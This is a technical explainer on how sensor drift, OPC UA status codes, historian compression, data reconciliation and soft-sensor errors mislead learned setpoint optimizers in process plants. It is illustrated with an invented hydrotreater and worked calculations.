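# Quality of measurements and soft sensors feeding learned supervisory optimizers

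## How a learned optimizer gets its view of a plant

A learned supervisory optimizer is a trained model that chooses setpoints for an industrial plant such as a refinery or a chemical works. A setpoint is the target value that a control loop tries to hold, such as the temperature of a stream entering a reactor. The optimizer updates the setpoints every few minutes, usually to save energy or to make more of the most valuable product, and the plant's ordinary control system carries them out. Its only information about the plant comes from instrument readings, estimates that other models compute from those readings, and laboratory results that arrive hours after an operator drew the sample. Any of these can be wrong or out of date and still look normal, in which case the optimizer chooses setpoints suited to a condition the plant is not in.

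Many plants already optimize automatically with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to predict the plant's response and plans moves within limits. Tan (2026), in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, argues on behalf of the vendor Imubit that the linear models in conventional MPC cannot follow ageing catalyst or slow fouling, and that a model trained on years of plant history can. Imubit then trains its controllers against that learned model by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a controller for the results of its actions. Imubit has a commercial interest in this argument, but its criticism of linear models is reasonable. Whether it is right makes little difference to the question of measurement, because MPC and a neural network use readings from the same thermocouples.

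### From the instrument to the setpoint

This example uses an invented diesel hydrotreater, a refinery unit that removes sulfur from diesel. A furnace heats the diesel together with hydrogen, and the mixture flows down through a bed of catalyst, where the hydrogen reacts with the sulfur compounds and carries the sulfur off as a gas. The reaction releases heat, so the bed is hotter at the bottom than at the top. Running the bed hotter removes more sulfur, but it also burns more fuel, ages the catalyst faster and brings the bed closer to a temperature limit, beyond which the reactions may release heat faster than the unit can carry it away.

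The round numbers in this example are also invented. The inlet temperature setpoint is 340 °C, and the hottest point of the bed is at 370 °C, where the operating limit is 385 °C. The diesel may contain at most 10 parts per million (ppm) of sulfur, and the optimizer's target is 8 ppm. The 2 ppm gap is the back-off, the margin a plant keeps between its target and a limit to allow for error. Raising the inlet temperature by 1 °C makes the whole bed 1 °C hotter and lowers the product sulfur by 0.5 ppm.

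The instruments, such as the thermocouple at the reactor inlet, sit at the bottom of the control stack. The thermocouple's signal goes to the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's ordinary control system, which runs the loops. The inlet loop compares the reading with the setpoint every second or so and opens or closes the furnace's fuel valve to reduce the difference. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) places this regulatory layer at the foundation and the choice of setpoints for economic ends above it. MPC often sits between the two. In one design in the survey, an RL agent sets economic schedules and an MPC below it keeps the process inside its constraints. The hydrotreater has the same arrangement, with the optimizer on top.

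The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors and valves, takes no setpoints from the optimizer, and shuts the unit down if the bed reaches a dangerous temperature, say 410 °C.

Products connect to the control stack at different levels. Imubit's *AI first optimization and control* describes a controller that writes either to the plant's existing advanced control layer, usually MPC, or directly to the DCS, and that operators can override at any time. A system at an ENEOS refinery in Japan adjusts 13 valves at once, so it does more than write setpoints, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation of crude oil* (2024). Yokogawa (2025) announced that several RL agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the DCS in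 a way that keeps the plant's existing safety functions active, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

Suppose the optimizer writes 342 °C in place of 340. The MPC layer may spread the move over several steps, or cut it short if it predicts that a limit would be breached. The DCS loop's reading is then two degrees below target, so the loop opens the fuel valve. The inlet settles at 342 within minutes. The extra heat takes longer to move down the bed. The product sulfur falls after that, and the laboratory confirms the change some hours later.

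The 342 °C setpoint carries no record of the reason for it, so the loop drives the inlet to that temperature whether or not the reason was sound. A well-tuned loop gets there sooner. The barriers along the way are bounds on the setpoint and on the size of a single move, the limits inside the MPC, and finally the SIS. They are good at stopping large moves and extreme states, but a two-degree move based on a false reading will usually pass all of them. If the false reading comes from the bed thermocouple that the MPC uses for its own limit, the error also shifts the actual temperature at which that limit takes effect.

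### The feedback loop

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) treats accidents as failures of control. A controller issues commands based on its process model, which is its set of beliefs about the current state of the plant, and feedback from the plant updates that model. The process model is a mental model in a human operator, but in software it may be only the variables that the algorithm reads before it decides. Analysts using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method based on this view, look for commands that would be unsafe and then for the reasons a controller might issue them.

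Leveson uses "process model" to mean a picture of the plant's current state, such as the sulfur being at 8 ppm and the bed at 370 °C. Control engineers also use the term for the equations or network that predict how a plant will respond to a move. An optimizer can have an excellent predictive model and a wrong picture of the current state, and more training on old plant data will not necessarily correct that picture. According to Leveson, feedback can make this picture wrong by being incorrect, missing or delayed.

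In the hydrotreater, instruments, the soft sensor and the laboratory measure or estimate the true bed temperature and the true sulfur content of the diesel. The optimizer uses the resulting numbers as its view of the plant and chooses the setpoint accordingly. The lower-level control loops then use the setpoint to change the true temperature and sulfur content. An error in the numbers therefore changes the plant itself, and the next set of numbers comes from the altered plant.

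The mathematics of RL starts from a more comfortable place. Bloor and colleagues write the plant as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time step $t$, $u_t$ the controller's action (here the setpoint) and $d_t$ the disturbances and uncertain parameters. Training looks for a policy, a rule $\pi$ that maps the state to an action, so as to minimize the expected total cost. The state must also stay within its limits with a probability of at least $1 - \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the risk that the designer tolerates.

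In a real hydrotreater, the policy receives an estimate $\hat{x}_t$ of the true state $x_t$ and computes $\pi(\hat{x}_t)$. It can also only check the limit against $\hat{x}_t$, so unless the designer has modelled the measurement error, a guarantee to keep the bed below 385 °C with 99% probability applies to the reading rather than the actual temperature. RL has a branch for partial observability, where a controller receives only part of the state. Designers also commonly supply some history along with the latest values. Tan reports that Imubit's models use one to two hours of continuous plant data as context. History helps with noise and process lags, but it does little to correct for a thermocouple that has read low for a month.

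### Three paths, and what to ask of each

Measured signals such as temperatures, pressures and flows reach the optimizer through the DCS within seconds, each with a quality status, usually good, uncertain or bad. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports 930 sensors to monitor for a single crude distillation unit, far more than an operator can check by eye.

Sulfur is harder to measure than temperature, and the invented hydrotreater has no instrument for it. Instead, it has a soft sensor, a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from easily measured ones. This one estimates the product sulfur from the bed temperature. Refiners often call such models inferentials. The estimate looks like any other signal on the operator's screen and refreshes just as often, but it is calculated, so it includes any thermocouple error as well as the model's own. The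 people who build the optimizer may well build the soft sensors too, as Imubit did for a distillation column at Big West's refinery, according to PTQ (2025). Plants can now also get both from the DCS maker. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a DCS release, on sale since November 19, 2026, with "AI control" and "AI estimation" as standard functions. "AI control" is an RL controller. "AI estimation" is a soft sensor that estimates a concentration or a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and shows how much each input contributed, according to the machine-written French digest Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026).

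Laboratory analysis is a slow source of measurements, but ordinarily the most trusted one. In the hydrotreater, an operator draws a diesel sample every 8 hours, and the laboratory reports its sulfur content 2 hours later. The result for the 08:00 sample arrives at 10:00, and the next result arrives at 18:00. Just before 18:00, the newest result is therefore for diesel sampled 10 hours earlier. The optimizer writes its setpoint every 5 minutes, so it has made 120 decisions since that sample was drawn.

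A value on any of these paths can be inaccurate, out of date or mislabelled, and it often has one of these faults without the others. The 08:00 sulfur result may be accurate to a tenth of a ppm but not reflect the feed that arrived at noon. If someone enters it in the database under 10:00, when the result came in, it is accurate but mislabelled, and any software that compares it with the soft sensor's 10:00 estimate will compare two different batches of diesel. Status labels can also be wrong. A signal that froze an hour ago may still have the status "good", and a healthy thermocouple with the status "bad" may drop out of the calculation, which leaves the optimizer with less information than the plant could provide.

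A small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed. If the thermocouple at the hottest point of the bed begins to read 2 °C low, the screen shows 368 °C when the bed is at 370 °C. The soft sensor estimates more sulfur when the bed is cooler, so its estimate rises from 8 ppm to 9 ppm. The optimizer responds correctly to that estimate and raises the inlet setpoint by 2 °C. The bed goes to 372 °C, the screen returns to 370 °C, and the sulfur estimate returns to 8 ppm, although the true figure is now 7 ppm. Every value is fresh and has the status "good". The bed appears to be 15 °C below its operating limit but is only 13 °C below it, because the same thermocouple feeds both the sulfur estimate and the limit check.

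The only visible sign is an inlet setpoint two degrees higher than before. An operator could easily attribute the increase to ageing catalyst, which requires the same adjustment. The laboratory will eventually report 7 ppm where the soft sensor gives 8, a difference small enough to be mistaken for scatter.

### A system that writes and a system that advises

Imubit's optimizer, as Tan describes it, is a current example of closed-loop operation. Its agents generate new setpoints every few minutes and send them to the layers below without an operator having to approve each one. The objective is economic, such as product margin or energy efficiency, within safety and equipment constraints.

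With COMPAS, a system from the chemical company Evonik Oxeno, the operator still decides how to run the plant. In November 2026, Evonik said the system was in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Its engineers first built a physical simulation of the process and validated it against real operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second, where the original calculations could take hours. The trained models use live process data to recommend an efficient way to run the plant, and the operator sees the recommendation on a dashboard.

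One application is the separation of 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of very similar molecules, which takes a lot of steam. Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications and more than 8.8% lower carbon dioxide emissions. Plants of this kind traditionally run with a safety margin on product quality, which takes extra energy. COMPAS helps operators find the point where the product still meets its specification using less energy. But the margin also absorbed measurement error, so a plant that runs closer to its specification, even with a good model, has less room for an analyzer or soft sensor that is slightly off.

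Operator approval protects only partly against bad feedback. An operator may know that a technician worked on a transmitter that morning, or may have the latest laboratory sheet, and can reject a recommendation that conflicts with that information. But the operator's screen mostly draws on the same DCS signals as the model, so a recommendation based on a plausible false reading will look plausible to the operator too. Imubit suggests that plants start in advisory mode and move to closed loop as trust builds. That seems sensible, but months of good advice based on healthy instruments are little evidence of how the same model will behave with a faulty one.

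There are several kinds of evidence about how much damage such errors do. Engineers can work out what a given error must lead to, as with the two-degree thermocouple, but not how often it occurs. In a simulation, researchers know the true state and can inject a fault and measure the harm, but they can test only the faults someone thought to try, in a plant simpler than a real one. Plant records and surveys cover real instruments and working habits, but they seldom contain the true state, and many of the published ones come from vendors or from owners proud of their plants. Hazard analysis can identify a dangerous combination before it has ever happened, but not how likely it is.

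## Measured signals: quality flags, validation checks and the faults they miss

The thermocouple at the hottest point of the hydrotreater's bed produces a small voltage that, in a common type, rises by roughly 40 microvolts per degree. A transmitter converts this voltage to a temperature and sends it to the DCS. If the wire breaks, the circuit opens and the transmitter can report a failure at once. But if years of heat have changed the metal so that it produces 80 microvolts too little, the transmitter receives the same voltage that an accurate thermocouple would produce in a bed about two degrees cooler. The safeguards between the transmitter and the optimizer are much worse at detecting this drift than at detecting a broken wire, which they catch well.

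### What travels with the number

Modern transmitters run diagnostics on themselves. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has a recommendation called NE 107 on how they should report the results. It covers only sensors and actuators, according to NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised*, so a soft sensor falls outside it. The OPC Foundation's *4.5.4 DeviceHealth Interface* defines four conditions besides normal operation:

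- "Failure" is a malfunction of the device or its peripherals.
- "Check function" means that someone is testing or reconfiguring the device, or has entered a substitute value.
- "Off-spec" means that the device is working outside its specified range or that its diagnostics have found a deviation.
- "Maintenance required" means that the output is still valid but that wear or deposits will soon limit the device.

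Control Global's *Profound and Detailed* gives internal measurement drift as one cause of the off-spec signal. But a transmitter can only report drift it can detect, and the transmitter on the aged thermocouple has no second temperature reading to compare with the first.

The reading then goes to other software, often through OPC UA, a standard for exchanging plant data that attaches a status code to the number. Two bits of that code give its severity. The OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* defines "good" to mean that software may use the result, "uncertain" that the result might not suit some purposes, and "bad" that software cannot use it. The OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* requires the server to replace a bad value with a null, an explicit "no value", and requires software to check at least the severity before using any number. It also requires a server that doesn't support status information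 to return "good". A "good" label can therefore mean either that a device's self-check found no fault or that nothing checked the signal at all, and neither shows that the number matches the temperature of the bed.

The rest of the code can give a reason for the status. Under the OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes*, a manually entered value may be uncertain (a "substitute value") or good (a "local override", which typically means that someone disconnected the input and forced a value). If a technician forces the bed temperature to 370 °C during maintenance and forgets to remove the override, the signal stays at 370 °C with the status "good". A value is marked uncertain for reduced accuracy only if the device can detect the loss of accuracy.

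Older systems use the labels differently. According to Schneider Electric, a server using OPC DA, the predecessor of OPC UA, could return an old value marked "bad" after a communication error, and the application could still use it. OPC UA marks such a value "uncertain". In a plant that uses both standards, a filter that discards only "bad" values would drop the reading from one unit and keep it from another after the same kind of error.

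The severity does not show how old a value is either. The OPC Foundation leaves the receiving software to work that out from two timestamps. The source timestamp shows when the value or its status last changed. The server timestamp shows when the server received the value or last had grounds to treat it as accurate. In the OPC Foundation's example, a device checks its reading every half second but sends it only when it changes, and it last sent one three minutes ago. The server timestamp still advances every half second, because if the connection is working and no new reading arrives, the value has not changed. A transmitter frozen at 370 °C therefore produces the same pair of timestamps as a working transmitter in a bed that is steady at 370 °C. When the connection fails, the server timestamp shows only when the server last checked the connection, and there is no longer a record of when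 the value was last known to be true.

### Gateways and historians

An optimizer that runs outside the control system often gets its data through a gateway. Many gateways use Sparkplug, a message format from the Eclipse Foundation that requires a quality property only when the quality is not good. Sparkplug has codes for bad, good and stale but none for uncertain, so whoever configures the gateway must decide how to translate uncertain readings. *Basic Message Components*, documentation from the Sparkplug software maker Cirrus Link, explains that the company's modules often leave out good qualities and that a missing quality counts as good. This saves bandwidth, but if a program along the way strips the property from a bad reading, the next program will treat that reading as good.

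The industrial data platform in Cognite's *Reference* also treats a missing status as good. By default, it treats uncertain values as bad and leaves bad values out of its responses. This keeps these values away from the optimizer but leaves gaps, and software that fills the gaps may not record doing so.

Historians, the databases that store plant signals for years, can also alter the data. *Exception, Compression, and their Impacts on PI System Performance* (Bregenzer, 2023), written for the vendor AVEVA, describes two tests that its PI System applies. An exception test first drops readings that stay within a narrow band around the last one sent. A compression test, called the "swinging door", then drops points that a straight line between stored points can reproduce within a tolerance. The example settings for a non-critical temperature are a band of 0.5 °C and a tolerance of 1 °C, with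 up to 10 minutes between sent values and up to 8 hours between stored ones. An optimizer that reads such a signal every 5 minutes can receive the same temperature at two successive decisions even when the thermocouple is working correctly.

Bregenzer argues that modest compression settings lose nothing the instrument could resolve. In 14 signals from a refining customer, the compressed data never differed from the original by as much as the precision of the measurement. In *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) compressed three flow signals from BP and found that compression shifted the mean and reduced the variance. The shift was only a small percentage of the signal's standard deviation, but a leak can also shift a mean slightly, so an engineer could mistake one for the other. They advise using archived data only up to a compression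 factor of 3, and then with caution, whereas Bregenzer gives 3 to 1 as the suggested *minimum*. They disagree partly because Bregenzer starts from the precision of the instrument, while Thornhill and colleagues started from a chosen compression factor. Some archives do have crude settings. In one industrial data set of 21 signals, Thornhill and colleagues estimated factors of up to 94, and only five signals were at 3 or below.

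*Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) points out that many plants have since switched compression off, but that the older years in their archives may still suffer from it. A learned optimizer may train on those years. Where the historian draws straight lines between stored readings, the value it returns for noon can depend on a reading from two o'clock, whereas a live signal can't depend on later readings. The archive may also contain few examples of faults. According to GE's *Notes on Collector and Archive Compression*, when bad samples arrive one after another, one historian collects only the first until the quality changes.

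### Checks on the value itself

Since the labels leave so much open, engineers also test the numbers. A range check rejects a bed temperature of −20 °C or 900 °C. Siang and colleagues recommend discarding data outside the normal operating range, but they warn that a simple statistical rule may not find that range. A common rule rejects a value $x_t$ if

$$|x_t - \mu| > 3\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the data. Suppose the bed spends half its time at 350 °C and half at 370 °C, with a scatter of 1 °C around each. The mean is 360 °C, the standard deviation is about 10 °C, and the rule accepts anything from 330 to 390 °C. A thermocouple that reads 20 °C low in the hotter mode passes. Siang and colleagues suggest a moving time window or a model-based test instead. They also warn that a signal in the historian may not be the raw measurement, because the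 DCS may have filtered or clipped it first. If the DCS clips a signal to its normal range, the signal can never fail a range check.

A rate-of-change check compares successive readings. A catalyst bed heats slowly, so a jump of 10 °C in one second must come from the instrument or its wiring. The check is good at catching loose connections and electrical spikes. It can also flag an accurate reading, such as the first one after a technician corrects a thermocouple that has read far too low for months.

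A frozen-value check flags a signal that moves less than its usual noise. Siang and colleagues treat a signal that never moves as a possible fault in the instrument or the historian. If an exception test has already removed the noise, healthy values can be 10 minutes apart, so the check has to wait longer than that. By then the optimizer has made at least two decisions with the frozen value.

Comparing redundant sensors is a much stronger check because it adds independent information. If two thermocouples at the same point disagree, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which. With three, software can take the middle value, which a single faulty sensor cannot move outside the range of the two healthy ones. Siang and colleagues advise that a model is unlikely to need both of two redundant temperature sensors, since every extra input is another point of failure. That is sensible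 for the model, but the plant should still send the second sensor's readings to the validation software.

### Data reconciliation

Flow meters can be checked against one another without duplicate meters, because at steady state the flow into a piece of equipment equals the flow out. Data reconciliation adjusts the readings until they satisfy these flow balances. Siang and colleagues recommend it along with gross error detection, which looks for errors too large to be ordinary noise, such as a bias in a meter or a leak missing from the balance.

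Let $y$ be the measured flows, $x$ the true flows and $V$ the covariance matrix of the random measurement errors. Each row of a matrix $A$ expresses one balance, so that $Ax = 0$. Reconciliation finds the flows that satisfy the balances and lie closest to the readings, with more weight on the more precise meters:

$$\min_x\ (y-x)^T V^{-1}(y-x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax = 0.$$

With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\lambda$, the solution has the form $\hat{x} = y - VA^T\lambda$. Multiplying by $A$ and setting $A\hat{x} = 0$ gives $\lambda = (AVA^T)^{-1}Ay$, and therefore

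$$\hat{x} = y - VA^T(AVA^T)^{-1}Ay.$$

Suppose one stream splits into two, and the meters read 100 in and 64 and 40 out. The meters' errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then $A = (1, -1, -1)$, $V$ is the identity matrix and the imbalance $Ay$ is −4. Its variance $AVA^T$ is 3, so its standard deviation is about 1.73 and the imbalance is 2.3 standard deviations from zero. Noise alone would produce an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time.

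A test at the 5% level (a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations) reports an error here, but a test at the 1% level (2.58 standard deviations) does not. At the 5% level, a check that runs every 5 minutes would raise about 14 false alarms a day, and a plant would probably soon stop using it.

The reconciled flows are 101.33 in and 62.67 and 38.67 out, which balance. Suppose the true flows are 100, 60 and 40, so that only the meter reading 64 is wrong. Reconciliation reduced its error from 4 to 2.67 but moved the two correct readings away from the truth by 1.33 each. An optimizer that receives only the reconciled flows therefore gets three values that are consistent with each other but wrong.

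The test detects an error but does not locate it. The same imbalance would arise if the inlet meter read 4 too low, if either outlet meter read 4 too high, or if an unmeasured stream of 4 entered the equipment. A common way to find the faulty meter is to divide each correction by its standard deviation and look for the largest result. Here the result is 2.3 for all three meters, so this method does not single out any of them.

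Locating the error requires another measurement. Suppose a fourth meter, downstream of the one reading 64 on the same line, reads 60. There are now two balances, and the same calculation gives 1.3 for the inlet meter, 3.1 for the meter reading 64, 1.3 for the other outlet and 2.1 for the new meter. The faulty meter has the largest value, and the remaining readings agree exactly when it is excluded.

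A mass balance misses some measurement errors, however good the mathematics is. If the inlet meter and one outlet meter both read 4 too high, the imbalance is zero. In the three-meter case, a single meter has to be off by about 3.4 before the average imbalance reaches even the 5% threshold. A slowly filling vessel also produces an imbalance, even when every meter is correct. A mass balance does not check the hydrotreater's bed temperature. An energy balance does include temperatures, but it also includes the heat of reaction, which changes with the feed and the catalyst.

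### What the controller does with a bad input

A controller needs a rule for what to do when a measurement's status turns bad or a check fails. In MPC practice, the controller may hold the last value, predict the missing one, drop the variable or switch off.

*Model Predictive Control of Once Through Steam Generator Steam Quality* (Qi, Shukeir and Kadali, 2015) describes how Suncor, a Canadian oil company, combined the last two on steam generators in which water flows through six parallel passes of tubing. The MPC controls steam quality, the share of the steam and water mixture that is vapour. If the estimate for one pass goes bad, the MPC drops that pass, and its flow loop returns to an equal share of the water. If three or more go bad, the MPC drops all six passes, because comparisons among the rest are unlikely to reflect the real process. If the overall estimate goes bad, the whole controller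 switches off. The engineers could have switched only the firing rate to local control, but they and others at the company preferred the full switch-off as a safety precaution.

MPC can drop a variable because its model consists of separate relations between named variables, and the controller can solve the problem with one of them removed. A typical neural network trained on 40 inputs needs 40 numbers every time, so software has to replace any missing input, perhaps with a zero, an average from the training data or the last good value.

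A zero is far outside the training data, where neural networks can be unreliable, as Qin and Badgwell note in a 2003 survey of commercial MPC products. In one common type of network, the derivatives fall to zero there, so the model predicts that control moves will have almost no effect. One product in the survey, Aspen Target, computes a confidence index and gradually switches from the network to a linear model when the index is poor. Such an index could catch a zero, but it would probably miss an average or a held value because those look like ordinary data.

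Holding the last value works for a gap of a few seconds. Over a longer gap it can do harm, because the value no longer responds to the optimizer's moves. Suppose the link to the bed thermocouple fails during a brief dip, with the reading at 368 °C. The sulfur estimate goes to 9 ppm, and the optimizer raises the inlet temperature by 2 °C. The bed warms up, but the held value stays at 368 °C and the estimate at 9 ppm. An optimizer that works in increments therefore raises the inlet by another 2 °C every five minutes. Once the dip has passed and the bed is back at its usual 370 °C, eight such moves take it to 386 °C, above the operating limit. The limit check in the MPC uses the same held 368 °C, so only the bounds on the setpoint and finally the SIS can stop the rise. An optimizer that computes an absolute setpoint from current values would stop after the first move, since the same inputs give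 the same output.

Predicting the missing value avoids this runaway. An MPC typically adds a constant correction to its predictions, equal to the difference between the latest measurement and its predicted value. During a gap it can keep the last correction and continue predicting. Wojsznis, Blevins and colleagues applied for a patent in 2015 on an MPC that operates normally even when readings from wireless sensors arrive much less often than the controller acts. The vendor Phaidra also recommends filling in values to keep an AI system running until someone repairs a sensor that has drifted or dropped out. For short gaps, prediction is better than holding the last reading, because the predicted bed temperature rises when the inlet temperature does. But the prediction contains no new information about the bed. If a learned model receives only the numbers, its data will show the plant responding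 exactly as expected, even if a change of feed has made the real bed much hotter.

Switching off the optimizer is the only one of these responses that needs no substitute value. The last setpoints stay in the loops, and the operators take over. However, the plant loses the optimizer's benefit each time, and frequent interruptions put pressure on engineers to loosen the checks.

A designer can also give the model the status and age of each value as extra inputs. The model then has to learn how to use them, and an archive with few bad values provides few examples.

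### A slow drift with the status "good"

Validation checks catch most faults that make a signal jump, freeze or disappear, and MPC has run on checked signals for decades, so one can reasonably argue that validation is enough. Drift in the aged thermocouple is harder to catch. Suppose its error grows steadily over 30 days until it reads 2 °C low, while its noise stays normal, its transmitter reports no fault and its status remains "good". The limits in this table are invented, but an engineer could reasonably choose them.

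| Check | Limit | Effect of the drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 300 to 385 °C | Reading stays within about 2 °C of 370 °C | Not detected |
| Rate of change | 1 °C per minute | About 0.00005 °C per minute | Not detected |
| Frozen value | No movement for 15 minutes | Normal noise continues | Not detected |
| Difference from a second thermocouple | 5 °C, to allow for uneven flow through the bed | 2 °C at the end | Not detected |
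| Change in the daily average of that difference | 0.5 °C | 2 °C at the end | Detected after about 8 days |

Validation can therefore catch this drift, but only if the plant has an independent measurement and someone tracks the difference over days.

The optimizer compensates for the falling reading, so the displayed bed temperature stays at about 370 °C all month. The drift shows up only in how much hotter the bed appears to be than the inlet, which falls from 30 °C at the start of the month to 28 °C at the end. A check on that difference could flag the drop, but an ageing catalyst can cause the same drop by releasing less heat.

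Qi and colleagues found sensor drift at Suncor, where the measured outlet temperatures of the six passes drifted over three days. The steam there is saturated, so its temperature depends only on its pressure. Neither the pressure nor the temperature at the common outlet had changed, so the transmitters had to be at fault. The drift moved the estimated steam quality of one pass by 2%, but the laboratory samples showed no such change. For comparison, the upper limit on steam quality is 80%, and the new controller ran the overall average at 77.64%.

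The paper does not give the status of the transmitters during the drift. But all six passes drifted together and by similar amounts, so comparing them with each other would have shown very little. The engineers found the fault by examining the trends and comparing them with the pressure. They then had the MPC control each pass's deviation from the average of all six, which largely cancels a shared error, and the effect on their example pass fell below 0.5%. This protects the balance between the passes but not overall steam quality, which the MPC controls with a separate estimate based on water flows and laboratory samples.

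Periodic calibration is the traditional defence against drift, but it can find only errors larger than its tolerance. An example table in Bregenzer's presentation allows ±2 °C for temperature transmitters classed as "system critical", which are calibrated every three years. If the hydrotreater's bed thermocouple were in that class, it could read 2 °C low and still pass calibration, and the real margin between the bed and its limit would then be 13 °C instead of 15 °C.

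## Soft sensors: how errors in a learned estimate turn into setpoint moves

The aged thermocouple in the hydrotreater also feeds the soft sensor, so its error reaches the optimizer a second time, as an error in the estimated sulfur content. The soft sensor adds errors of its own because its weights come from old plant records and hold only while the plant behaves as it did then. The optimizer makes these errors worse, which an operator reading the same estimate would not, because it searches many possible setpoints for the one with the best estimate. It may choose a setpoint that looks best only because its estimate has the largest error in the favorable direction.

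### Building the estimate

*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual routine for preparing data to train a soft sensor. Engineers choose inputs from their knowledge of the process, or with a statistical method that discards unhelpful ones. They delete outliers and rows with missing values. Then they keep only the times that have a laboratory result, because the model needs a known answer to learn from. Plants typically sample a quality variable once per 8-hour shift or once a day, so most of the record goes unused.

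Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021), in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, studied a unit at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava that hydrotreats a heavier oil than diesel. Almost two years of operation gave them 34,845 time points from the online instruments and 689 laboratory results. They wanted to estimate the temperature by which 95% of the product has boiled off, a measure of its purity. Operators and managers helped them cut about 1,000 recorded variables down to 30 candidate inputs. For the same unit, Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors*, averaged the minute-by-minute readings over half an hour and paired each laboratory result with the corresponding half hour. *Multi-task and few-shot learning in virtual flow metering* (2023) notes that soft sensors are most useful where measurements are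 scarce or poor, which is also where one would expect learned models to do badly.

Cleaning can throw away good data along with the bad. One common test measures how far a set of readings $m$ lies from the average $\mu$ of the record, allowing for the way the readings usually vary together:

$$d = (m-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (m-\mu),$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. After Mojto and colleagues had removed the shutdowns from the Bratislava data, this test flagged 13,874 of the remaining points as outliers, almost half. The unit had run in several distinct steady states, and the test measures distance from a single centre. They chose a more robust method, which still flagged about 10,000. An engineer who deletes a genuine but unusual operating state gets a tidier fit and a soft sensor with no experience of that state.

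The fit is often linear, with an estimate of the form $\hat{y} = a_0 + m^{\top}a$. Ordinary least squares finds the weights $a$ that minimize the squared error, but the individual weights become unreliable when inputs move together. Suppose two thermocouples sit side by side in the bed, and sulfur falls by 0.8 ppm per degree. The records determine the sum of the two weights well (−0.8) but their difference poorly, so least squares may return −3.0 and +2.2. The error doesn't show in the estimate while the thermocouples agree, but if the first one starts to read 5 °C low, the estimate jumps by 15 ppm.

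Partial least squares (PLS) avoids most of this. With the inputs in a centred and scaled matrix $M$ and the laboratory values in $y$, it computes the direction in which the inputs vary most closely with the output,

$$w = \frac{M^{\top}y}{\lVert M^{\top}y\rVert}, \qquad t = Mw,$$

and regresses $y$ on the single combined variable $t$. It then subtracts what $t$ explains and repeats the step on the remainder, stopping after a few such components. The twin thermocouples have nearly the same covariance with sulfur, so they get about −0.4 each, and the same 5 °C fault moves the estimate by 2 ppm.

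A neural network replaces the weighted sum with layers of weighted sums passed through a nonlinear function, which lets it fit nonlinear relations. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, to keep the network from memorizing a few hundred laboratory results. Published evidence suggests that neural networks are more popular with researchers than in plants. In Lawrence and colleagues' count of 534 publications on data-driven methods from 2015 to 2023, 87 used deep networks and none of them reported industrial use, compared with three of the 60 that used PLS. Only 13 of the 534 reported industrial use, but companies have little reason to publish, so the true number of industrial applications must be higher.

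Engineers then validate the model on held-out data, run it in the DCS for a while to compare its estimates with laboratory results, and finally let a control loop use it. The old controls still operate the plant during the trial run, so the trial tests the estimate at the settings operators prefer. It doesn't show how the estimate performs at the settings an optimizer will choose once it acts on it.

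### A thermocouple that reads 5 °C low

To keep the arithmetic simple, the hydrotreater gets new invented numbers here. The true sulfur content in ppm is

$$s = 10 - 0.8\,(T - 350),$$

where $T$ is the true bed temperature in °C. The soft sensor has learned exactly this formula, so its fit is perfect. The optimizer aims for an estimate of 10 ppm with no back-off, and the operating limit on the bed is 365 °C.

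Now suppose the thermocouple reads 5 °C low. At a true 350 °C it shows 345 °C, and the soft sensor returns 10 − 0.8 × (−5) = 14 ppm. The diesel is exactly on specification, but the estimate is 4 ppm too high, so the optimizer raises the inlet setpoint until the estimate reaches 10 ppm. This happens when the thermocouple shows 350 °C. The bed is then at 355 °C and the diesel contains 6 ppm.

| | True bed temperature | Displayed | True sulfur | Estimated sulfur |
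|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 5 °C low, before the move | 350 °C | 345 °C | 10 ppm | 14 ppm |
| Reads 5 °C low, after the move | 355 °C | 350 °C | 6 ppm | 10 ppm |
| Reads 5 °C high, before the move | 350 °C | 355 °C | 10 ppm | 6 ppm |
| Reads 5 °C high, after the move | 345 °C | 350 °C | 14 ppm | 10 ppm |

After the move, the operator's screen looks the same in both cases, and the same as it would in a healthy plant. In general, if the thermocouple reads $T + b$, the optimizer brings the reading back to its usual value, which leaves the true temperature off by $-b$. A more accurate soft sensor fed by the same thermocouple would leave the bed at the same wrong temperature.

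A thermocouple that reads high leads to diesel with 14 ppm of sulfur, which the laboratory will catch. If it reads low, the diesel is cleaner than necessary, which few people investigate. The plant then uses more fuel, shortens the catalyst's life and loses part of its safety margin, because the bed is only 10 °C below its limit when the display shows 15 °C.

As in the earlier two-degree example, the sulfur estimate and the limit check share a thermocouple, so they will agree when an operator compares them, even if the thermocouple is wrong. They count as separate evidence only if their errors are independent. With a soft sensor, this dependence is easy to miss because the sulfur estimate is in ppm and the limit check is in degrees.

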